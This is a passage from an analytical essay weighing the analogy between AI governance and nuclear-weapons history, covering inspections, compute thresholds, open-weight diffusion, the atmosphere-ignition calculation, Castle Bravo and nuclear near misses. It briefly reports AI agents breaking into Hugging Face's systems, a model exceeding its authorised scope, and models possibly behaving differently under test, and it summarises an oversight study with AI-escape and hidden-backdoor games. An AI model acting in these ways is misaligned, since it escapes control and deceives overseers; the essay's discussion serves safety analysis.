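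The objection about private firms still holds almost entirely. The example of the contractors shows that a government can have companies build something dangerous without losing control of it, but not that it can control companies that already own the product and sell it to millions of people. Congress could pass a law like the one from 1946 for the most powerful AI models, but it would be taking the models from their owners, whereas in 1946 the government already owned the plants and the material.

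### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that between 15 and 25 states would have nuclear weapons within a decade. Four had them at the time, and nine have them now. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credits a "robust nonproliferation regime" with containing the spread. If he is right, governments have already limited the spread of a dangerous technology when many well-informed people thought they couldn't, which would be a strong precedent for controlling AI.

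The *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval republished gives a much more mixed account of why countries went without the bomb:

| What stopped or reversed the programme | Countries |
|---|---|
| American pressure, along with promises of protection, access to markets and threats to end military support | South Korea, Taiwan |
| Prolonged American and British pressure | Libya |
| Israeli air strikes | Iraq, Syria |
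| Cost | Sweden, Switzerland |
| A turn to regional cooperation after the return of democracy | Argentina, Brazil |
| The end of apartheid and the change in priorities that came with it | South Africa, which had built six warheads and dismantled them |

India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to withstand the pressure, and all four built it. China and France, which already had it, joined the NPT only in 1992. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations describes non-proliferation as a restriction that countries voluntarily place on themselves because they feel safe in an international system that the United States polices. According to the commentary, the Trump administration is destroying that system.

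The list doesn't show that the treaty was useless, because its effects are hard to separate from those of the pressure. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, while the United States was pressing it to give up its weapons programme, and a government that has signed a promise is easier to accuse of breaking it. Kennedy's figure is also a poor baseline, because he was warning about what might happen, and some of the countries that could have built a bomb never much wanted one. We can't observe what would have happened without the treaty, so we can't say how many countries it kept from building a bomb.

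Some of these restraints could work on AI. High cost still limits who can train the most advanced models, much as it deterred Sweden, but it doesn't stop a country from using a model that someone else has trained. Alliances might help more than expected. South Korea could do without a bomb because the United States promised to protect it, and an ally with reliable access to American models has less need to build its own. American pressure would be hardest to use on China, the country that matters most, because China doesn't depend on American protection. Nobody can plan for a political change comparable to the end of apartheid.

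### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and throughout the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and accounted for all of it. Meanwhile Iraqi scientists were working on a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings on the same site.

Governments had asked the inspectors to account for declared material. The inspectors had some legal authority to look for undeclared material too, but in practice they kept to declared sites. Their accounting could catch a country that stole from its own declared stock, but Iraq's enrichment programme had a separate supply.

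Iraq's uranium enrichment programme came to light only because the country invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. That June one team photographed lorries carrying away large pieces of enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. The equipment separated uranium isotopes with giant electromagnets, a method the Americans had used at Oak Ridge and then given up as wasteful. Western experts had not expected anyone to go back to it.

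Iraq is also a weak example of air strikes ending a nuclear programme. Israel destroyed a reactor at Tuwaitha in June 1981, but Iraq did most of its secret enrichment work afterwards. Historians disagree about how far the strike caused that work, though Iraq kept trying by a route that was harder to see from the air.

The IAEA's member states responded by expanding what inspectors could examine. In May 1997 the agency's board approved a model text called the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it has to report on its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at short notice and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, which can reveal enrichment long after the equipment has gone. About 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it remains voluntary.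 Iran signed it in 2003, applied it for some years and stopped in 2021.

Better inspection doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the results. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium samples didn't match its account of how much it had made. They asked to see two more sites, and North Korea refused. It left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Given this history, critics can't reject inspections for AI just because they would be incomplete, slow to improve and dependent on powerful governments. Nuclear inspections were all of those things and still seem to have been worth having. Röhrlich remarks that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. But these weaknesses also make the nuclear precedent less reassuring. A defender of the comparison can't use Iraq to argue that nuclear technology was as hard to control as AI,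 and then cite the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons as evidence that control works. The IAEA also took 27 years after the NPT came into force to correct its main blind spot. That delay was tolerable partly because Iraq needed most of a decade, and large buildings, to get as far as it did.

### Counting chips

Inspectors of AI would probably begin with compute. According to Hatz's summary, Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments can control chips in a way they can't control data and algorithms, because chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. The reasoning, which comes from nuclear control, is that if nobody can watch every use of a technology, governments should control an input that every user needs. Haydn Belfield, now at Google DeepMind, has proposed a strict version, described in the *Foreign Affairs* essay, in which only states that regulated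 AI well enough at home would be allowed to have powerful chips.

Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study of nuclear verification left him fairly hopeful about AI, advises governments to concentrate on things they can check. The history of nuclear testing fits his advice. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) begins in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete test ban. Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check that suspicious tremors were earthquakes, and Moscow would accept only two or three. They never agreed on a number. That August they signed a treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside, and both went on testing underground. An AI agreement on the same pattern would cover very large data centres but not what a company can do in a small one.

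A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. Bomb-grade uranium in a secret store is a violation wherever an inspector finds it. A chip in a data centre may be training a dangerous model or running a bank's customer service, and it looks the same in both cases. An inspector who has counted every chip still has to find out what the chips have been computing. Inspectors of enrichment plants face a similar problem, and they use cameras, seals and tests for particles of uranium more enriched than the owner declared. A chip leaves no such residue, so inspectors of AI would need records of past computations that the owner couldn't falsify. Baker's hopeful conclusion depends on somebody developing such records in time.

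### How much is too much

Another objection to counting chips, from Panda, is that inspectors can calculate a dangerous quantity of uranium or plutonium in advance, but not a dangerous quantity of compute. The quantities matter because efforts to stop the bomb's spread have concentrated on material rather than on secrecy. As Panda notes, the Manhattan Project's scientists understood before their first test that no single secret would keep other countries from building a bomb.

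The IAEA calls its threshold a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If that much weapon-ready material goes missing, inspectors aim to detect the loss within about a month.

These numbers are less exact than they look. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and critics at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in the 1990s that a skilled designer could build a bomb with far less. Plutonium is also hard to measure precisely at a large plant. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8,000 kilograms a year. If inspectors could measure that flow to within 1%, they would still be uncertain about 80 kilograms, or ten significant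 quantities, and would have to rely on cameras and seals to cover the gap. The nuclear thresholds are therefore partly conventions, and a defender of the comparison can argue that governments could agree on a convention for compute too.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, show what happens to such a threshold over time. The institute's capabilities index combines many tests into a single score.

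| Model | Released | Estimated operations in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 50 × 10^25 | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, China) | January 2026 | 0.58 × 10^25 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 took just over a quarter of the computation that went into GPT-4 and scored 22 points higher. The European threshold would have covered GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5. Grok 4 used about 86 times as much computation as Kimi K2.5 for about the same score. Epoch AI marks its figure for Grok 4 as speculative, and developers can train a model with little computation partly on the answers of one that took far more, which these totals wouldn't reflect. But the figures would have to be very wrong to be consistent with a fixed dangerous quantity of computation.

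Regulators can lower the threshold as methods improve, and the AI Act allows for this, but they would then have to monitor more and more computers, most of them doing harmless work. Bomb designers also learned to use less plutonium, but the laws of physics set a minimum, and nobody knows of a comparable minimum for compute. Panda's objection still holds, though it is a stronger argument against a permanent treaty limit than against a rule that officials revise every year. Inspectors can use a compute limit to identify the projects most likely to produce the next leap in capability, but they can't use it to reliably identify who already has the capabilities of earlier systems.

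### Four years and four months

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did. The closest thing to a regular measure of how quickly AI spreads is the gap between the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, about a twelfth of the Soviet delay. The gap of 8 points on Epoch's index was similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

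Other estimates differ somewhat. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives an average lag for open models of about three months in October 2025. An entry of 16 October 2026 puts the lag in computer-hacking ability at six to seven months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the hacking lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis Epoch AI's estimate of four months might be nearly eight, which is still about a sixth of the time the Soviet Union took to match the American atomic bomb.

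The two delays measure slightly different things. By 1949 only the Soviet Union had matched the bomb that the Americans tested in 1945, whereas an open model that matches an older closed one makes that level of ability available to everyone with the hardware to run it. But the closed models have improved by then, so whoever downloads the open one is still behind. We can therefore use the comparison to estimate how long only a few countries or companies are likely to have a particular dangerous ability, but not to predict whether the leader will lose its lead.

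The Soviet case also shows why copied model weights have no nuclear counterpart. Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it. But Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build a reactor and separate the plutonium, which took most of the next four years. Every further bomb needed more plutonium. By contrast, the expensive work in making an AI model is the training, which produces a file of weights. Anyone who copies that file has the finished model and can make more copies for almost nothing.

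A copied model still needs chips to run, so control over hardware would keep some of its value after a leak. A small group might run one copy of a stolen model, but it couldn't run the hundreds of thousands that a large company can. This protection is weaker than it might be, because Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up to a given level of frontier performance within a year or less. Some attacks also need little computation. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

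A government can also undo nuclear proliferation, as South Africa did when it dismantled its six warheads, but no one can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If the model has dangerous capabilities, Britain's institute, AISI, calls the resulting danger of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Gibbons quotes two experts who find nothing in nuclear weapons comparable to the public release of such a technology. Uncertainty in early nuclear history does not weaken this objection, which would be just as strong if the IAEA had failed completely.

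Some people defend the open release of AI models. Hugging Face, which hosts such models, used an open one to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that defences which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a gang of extortionists can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own.

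The months before an open model catches up could still be useful. AISI describes them as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. This aim is more modest than nuclear non-proliferation, which tried to keep most countries from ever getting the bomb. It accepts that nearly everyone will get the AI model and tries to make it less harmful by then. This works for software flaws, which engineers can fix, but less well when a model helps someone make a biological weapon, because the weakness is then in the human body.

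Preventing the spread itself requires acting before the weights are public, when only the developer and its own government can do much. This fits the view in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) that domestic governance is more urgent than building international frameworks, for both AI and nuclear weapons. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews of new models don't cover open ones so far. American rules could close that gap for American companies, but Kimi and GLM, two of the leading open models, are Chinese, and only Beijing can decide whether their developers may release the next versions.

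## Tests whose outcome the builders could not be sure of

Acting before a model's release means judging in advance what it will do, and critics see this as another difference between AI and nuclear weapons. People fear a bomb because it does what its makers intend, whereas much of the worry about advanced AI is that it may do something nobody intended, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

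Defenders of the comparison can reply that early bomb designers also set off devices whose effects they could only calculate. Before the first test, in 1945, they considered whether it might end all life on Earth. In 1954 they exploded a hydrogen bomb that was about two and a half times as powerful as they had expected.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer and a small group of physicists studied whether a fission bomb could set off a much larger explosion by fusing deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusion joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, and it needs enormous heat because nuclei repel each other and touch only when moving very fast. Edward Teller noticed that the bomb would also heat the surrounding air. If nitrogen nuclei in the air began to fuse and released enough energy to make nearby nuclei fuse too, the reaction might spread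 around the world.

Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the danger. According to Nautilus, Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck years later that it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Further calculations soon convinced the group, Teller included, that the reaction wouldn't spread. Ord says this had looked possible only because Teller's assumptions were very pessimistic. The German programme seems to have been less thorough. Albert Speer recalled asking Werner Heisenberg whether fission would certainly stay under control, and getting no final answer.

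The best-known version of the American argument is LA-602, a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the test. It isn't clear how closely they followed the wartime calculations. They compared the rate at which hot nitrogen releases energy through fusion with the rate at which it loses energy as radiation. The nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give off radiation when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes without heating the air nearby. Fusion can spread only if it produces energy faster than the radiation carries it away.

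Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse when they collide. Konopinski and his colleagues exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that any two nuclei with enough energy to touch would fuse, and that every fusion would release as much energy as the most powerful of the likely reactions. Even so, in their calculations the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a LessWrong post that works through the report, adds that later measurements put the chance of fusion at most at about half the assumed value.

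At lower temperatures, the energy losses were thousands of times greater than the gains. The gap narrowed as the temperature rose, but the losses were always at least 1.6 times the gains. That minimum applies at roughly 100 billion degrees, more than a thousand times hotter than the centre of a fission bomb. The bomb would also have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature, because the fastest particles would escape from a smaller ball and take their energy with them. By the post's estimate, the 1945 bomb fell short of this by a factor of about a hundred million. Using the measured chance of fusion would at least double the 1.6 margin, to about 3.2, and electrons also lose energy through Compton scattering.

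Konopinski and his colleagues still left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Teller had told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had then relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, confirmed that no explosion could ignite the Earth's air or oceans. Even if the sea had contained twenty times as much deuterium, igniting it would have taken a bomb of 20 million megatons.

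People who worry about AI often tell a more dramatic version of this story. In August 2026, OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao wrote in support of the "Pacing the Frontier" petition that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere and ran the test anyway. Zhao feared that competition with China would push AI developers into similar risks. The LessWrong post replies that the physicists had settled the question before the test, and that their concern had been nitrogen. The post is right on both counts, though it goes a little far in calling the probability zero. The episode is therefore poor evidence that people racing to build a powerful technology will risk everyone's lives. It does show that bomb designers once had a serious reason to fear that their device would do something they never intended, and that they had to settle the question by calculation.

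### The odds attributed to Compton

Many accounts add that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. The figure comes from his 1959 interview with Buck, but versions of it differ, and the highest cited here is about 90 times the lowest. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a Guardian report of May 2025, says he approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives three in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal.

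A better reason for doubt is that the argument in LA-602 doesn't produce odds. It compares two rates, and if the physics is right, the air won't burn. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, as saying that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities". In a 1991 interview described in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said he hadn't even thought about it while watching the test. But soon after the war he had told a Senate committee only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. At the test itself, the flash lasted so long that James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

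A probability does make sense as a measure of how far to trust the calculation. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the physicists had made a serious mistake, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the air would burn if they had. The risk of ignition would be one in 100,000, more than three times the limit attributed to Compton, even though the calculation ruled it out. All of that risk comes from the possibility of error, so it matters a great deal how well anyone had checked the work.

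Ord thinks the checking fell short. Wartime secrecy prevented any outside review, and the scientists wanted their country to have the bomb. He suggests that a "red team" could have argued the case against going ahead, and that a separate group of physicists could have repeated the analysis. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* defends the scientists on the grounds that some of the best physicists of their generation took the idea seriously, did the calculations and reviewed them together. Both views can be right, since the physicists did work through the problem, but everyone who checked the work was on the same side of the war.

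### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It was the first American hydrogen bomb to use a solid fuel, lithium deuteride. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, with a likely range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb and the largest of any US nuclear test.

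Lithium has two stable forms. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The designers wanted this reaction, so they enriched the fuel until lithium-6 made up 40% of the lithium, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. They assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would contribute nothing. But the fastest neutrons from fusion can split lithium-7 too, into helium, tritium and a spare neutron. The bomb therefore made far more tritium than the designers had allowed for, and the spare neutrons caused further reactions. Ord notes that the lithium-7 supplied more energy than the lithium-6.

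The organisers had positioned ships, drawn an exclusion zone and estimated the fallout for an explosion of five megatons, according to Warrior Maven's *Those Who Witnessed Castle Bravo Looked Into Armageddon*. Commanders went ahead although a late weather briefing had shown the winds becoming less favourable. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. It reached American servicemen, the people of Rongelap and other atolls, and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, which was outside the exclusion zone. The Navy didn't evacuate Rongelap until two days later, and many of the children there later developed thyroid tumours. The boat's radio operator died that September.

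Ord uses Bravo to ask how far anyone should have trusted the earlier calculation about igniting the atmosphere. The American weapons scientists got one of these two important fusion calculations right and the other, Bravo's, wrong, even though they had spent longer on Bravo's and knew more about it. Two cases are too few to establish an error rate, and they don't show that the atmosphere had a 50% chance of burning. Ord claims only that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation needed to be below 1%, and that Bravo makes it hard to be sure it was.

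The two calculations also had different purposes. Bravo's designers wanted to predict the most likely yield and used realistic numbers, so their estimate could be too high or too low. Koon, another bomb in the same series, produced about a tenth of the megaton its designers expected. Konopinski and his colleagues chose numbers that would make ignition look more likely than it was. That gave them a good deal of protection, but pessimistic numbers only help with reactions that somebody has thought of. Bravo's designers had left out the lithium-7 reaction, and a worst-case value for lithium-6 would not have revealed it.

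Bravo showed that bombs do not always do what their makers intend. Critics can still make a narrower objection. Bravo was more powerful than expected, but it exploded when and where its makers chose, and it could not hide its strength from the people who measured it. Unlike any nuclear weapon so far, an advanced AI system might notice that it is being tested and behave differently, which would keep its makers from foreseeing what it will do.

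### "Cannot rule out"

AI developers also try to find out what a model can do before they release it. OpenAI's internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said of the unreleased model Astra that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert opinion. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was expanding its tests and had paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

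On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra reached the critical level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned to release it, with stronger safeguards, and Fortune (2026) noted that it was the first model at this level that the company planned to release.

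The physicists of 1942 and OpenAI both began with a danger they couldn't rule out. The physicists eventually ruled theirs out, while OpenAI confirmed its own after 25 days. But the dangers were different. OpenAI's threshold describes what a model could do in the wrong hands and doesn't estimate how likely a disaster is. OpenAI could also limit who used the model and for what, whereas Compton had no comparable safeguard against igniting the atmosphere.

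Another similarity is that the testing itself can be dangerous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published between the two statements about Astra, raised the risks of developing and testing such models internally and promised stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. OpenAI then shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Acting without permission is closer to the fear in the original objection. OpenAI learned of the problem by running the model, much as the Bravo team learned about lithium-7 by detonating the bomb.

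The physicists who worried about the atmosphere didn't have to find out that way, because they had a theory. They didn't know how readily nitrogen fuses, but they could use the size of the nucleus to set an upper limit and show that the air wouldn't ignite even at that limit. AI developers have no equation that predicts a model's behaviour from its size and training data. They also don't know the upper limit of a model's ability to deceive its testers, so they can't calculate a worst case. Tests can reveal that a model is dangerous, as they did with Astra, but a model may pass them only because nobody tried the right thing.

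### The Compton constant

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, called on companies building superintelligence to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying that it's "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity. He hopes that if several companies agreed on a method and published their results, there would be political pressure for common safety rules.

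Tegmark and three of his students at MIT introduced the term in the paper that calls Compton's story apocryphal. They point out that other dangerous industries already have numerical limits. American regulators require aircraft to have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per flying hour, and nuclear reactors to have a chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year.

Engels and colleagues estimated a comparable number for AI by having weaker models try to supervise stronger ones in four games. In one, a model hid a malicious flaw in a program and a guard had to spot it. In another, a model played an AI trying to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months, while a second model monitored it and a third narrated and decided whether it had escaped. The other two were Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer, and a debate before a judge.

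The researchers rated the players as in chess, where someone rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. They then worked out how ratings in each game rose with a model's general ability. From this they estimated how often a chain of supervision would succeed, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks one that is stronger still. Every check has to succeed, so three checks that each work 80% of the time all succeed only about 51% of the time.

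When the strongest model was 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability, the best chain of supervisors succeeded 51.7% of the time in the debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games. No regulator would accept such failure rates for a reactor, but they aren't estimates of what would happen with a real superintelligence. Engels and colleagues warn that playing an AI that escapes is very different from escaping. In the escape game, stronger models weren't noticeably better at getting out, possibly because they all tried similar strategies.

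Their paper shows that researchers can define a failure rate for supervision and measure it in a game. Researchers don't have a theory that connects the game to the real world, whereas LA-602 could draw on nuclear physics. Any Compton constant calculated today, including Tegmark's 90%, would therefore be mostly judgement. Asking companies for one is still reasonable, because a company that publishes a number has to state its assumptions, and outsiders can then challenge them. Ord complained that no outsider could challenge the wartime calculations in this way.

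### One explosion and a million uses

The first atomic test showed within moments whether it would ignite the air, but a model that passes its tests goes on running for millions of people, who connect it to new tools and give it instructions that no tester tried. Engels and colleagues note that the risk compounds with many instances of a system. Suppose each use of a model carried a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, which is below the usual version of Compton's limit. After a million independent uses, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. Real uses aren't independent, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. This makes it more likely that no disaster happens, but also more likely that many copies fail together.

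Repeated use also has an advantage, because a developer can start with a few testers, watch for minor failures and withdraw the model as long as it hasn't published the weights. The physicists could not ignite a small part of the atmosphere first. But a gradual release is safer only if the failures start small and somebody notices them in time.

Nuclear tests and AI releases also both raise the question of consent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping the gap in an opening drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers can refuse, which the people of Rongelap could not do in 1954. Ord similarly doubts that a handful of scientists in one country had the right to decide for everyone else that they had checked the ignition problem thoroughly enough. AI companies still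 largely decide for themselves when they have tested a model enough to release it, so the comparison is fair on this point even if a model is nothing like a bomb.

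## Accidents, false alarms and luck

Castle Bravo was a planned detonation, but nuclear weapons have also fallen out of aircraft and burned in crashes, and computers have reported missile attacks that weren't happening. None of these accidents or false alarms led to a nuclear explosion or a nuclear war. Defenders of the comparison with AI cite them as a further answer to critics who say that bombs, unlike AI, do what people intend. If error has been a large part of the nuclear danger, people who worry about errors in AI can learn from decades of experience with nuclear weapons.

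How much they can learn depends on how close the near misses came and on what stopped them. Popular accounts often get both wrong.

### Two bombers

In the 1960s the US Air Force kept B-52s with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy all its bombers on the ground. Older bombs had a separate fissile core that went in only when the crew needed it, but newer ones came fully assembled. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), an officer assured President Eisenhower in 1958 that the chance of such a bomb exploding by accident "approaches zero".

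On 24 January 1961 one of these bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs of about 3.8 megatons each. To use such a bomb, the crew would first pull out a safety pin with a cord that ran to the cockpit. At Goldsboro the twisting bomb bay pulled the pin out of one bomb, which then went through the steps of a real attack. Its generator started, its pressure switches and timer ran, its parachute opened, and when it hit the ground it sent the signal to fire. One switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe" and prevented the explosion.

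The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) reported that this single switch had averted a blast 260 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima. That is about right. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes an internal film by engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, who said that the same type of switch had operated by accident in about thirty other incidents. But nobody reports how many accidents the switch went through without operating, so we can't use those thirty failures to estimate how likely it was to fail at Goldsboro.

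Some readers dismissed the story in 2013 because they thought the bomb had no fissile core, but Wellerstein points out that they had confused it with one the Air Force lost near Savannah, Georgia, in 1958. Only the first Goldsboro bomb came very close to exploding, though other people make the second sound even more frightening because searchers found its switch turned to "armed". According to the National Security Archive, the crash had turned the second bomb's switch but had also damaged the switch's contacts, and the bomb's high-voltage battery had never started because the parachute didn't open.

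The flights went on for seven more years. On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out aboard a B-52 near the American base at Thule, Greenland, after someone had put seat cushions too close to a heating vent. Six of the seven crew survived, but the plane crashed onto the sea ice with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The ordinary explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. They caused no nuclear explosion, because the bombs were designed so that setting off the explosives at a single point shouldn't start one. Press reports that a whole bomb still lies under the ice are probably wrong. The Danish researcher Svend Aage Christensen concluded in 2009 that the crash had destroyed all four and that searchers had been looking for a missing part. The Pentagon ended the flights only after Thule, as Arms Control Wonk (2013), a blog on nuclear policy, notes.

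### 27 October 1962

Two of the best-known near misses happened on the same day, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. The United States had discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and was blockading the island. American ships and planes were hunting four Soviet submarines nearby, each carrying one nuclear torpedo.

In the first incident, according to the National Security Archive (2022), the submarine B-59 had to surface at night to charge its batteries, after days of extreme heat and equipment breakdowns (see also National Security Archive, 2012). American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above it, shone searchlights and fired their guns nearby. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff,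 was still on the tower. He saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. This account includes no vote, unlike the popular version, in which three officers had to agree before firing, two voted to fire and Arkhipov refused.

Even this version is uncertain. The men who described Savitsky's order did not see the exchange on the tower, and Arkhipov never spoke publicly about his own part in it. The submarine commanders tried to keep the story quiet for almost 40 years. But if this version is roughly right, the world was lucky that Arkhipov, who could have been on any of the four submarines, was on Savitsky's.

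In the other incident, Captain Charles Maultsby was flying a U-2 spy plane from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect particles from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights hid the stars he was navigating by, and he strayed over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off to protect him. The American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because the crisis had put them on higher alert. The Soviet planes couldn't climb high enough to reach the U-2, the two groups never met, and Maultsby glided back to Alaska after running out of fuel. A Soviet crew shot down a different U-2 over Cuba the same day. The next day, Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that the Soviet side could easily have mistaken Maultsby's plane for a nuclear bomber.

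### Attacks that were not happening

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), staff were testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. This corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after months of investigation that the exact failure "could not be replicated".

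During the 1979 NORAD false alarm, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account for President Carter is attached to Odom's White House memo, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers noticed within sixty seconds that the satellites and radars, which were working normally, had detected no missiles, and they judged the alarm false in under six minutes. Kimball (2019) writes in an article for the Arms Control Association that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. Brown had reasons to reassure Carter, but his account was secret and Carter could check it.

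Brown also told Carter that new precautions had "eliminated" the possibility of a repeat. On 3 June 1980 a different fault caused another alarm. NORAD constantly tested its lines to other command centres by sending messages in the same form as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing 46-cent chip began replacing some zeros with twos. Screens at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed 2 missiles and then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. Three days later the fault came back while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and the crews started their engines again.

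One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at about 3 a.m. He was about to call the president when his assistant rang to say that other warning systems showed no attack. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, and Kimball to 3 June 1980. Kimball's date fits better because the June alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington.

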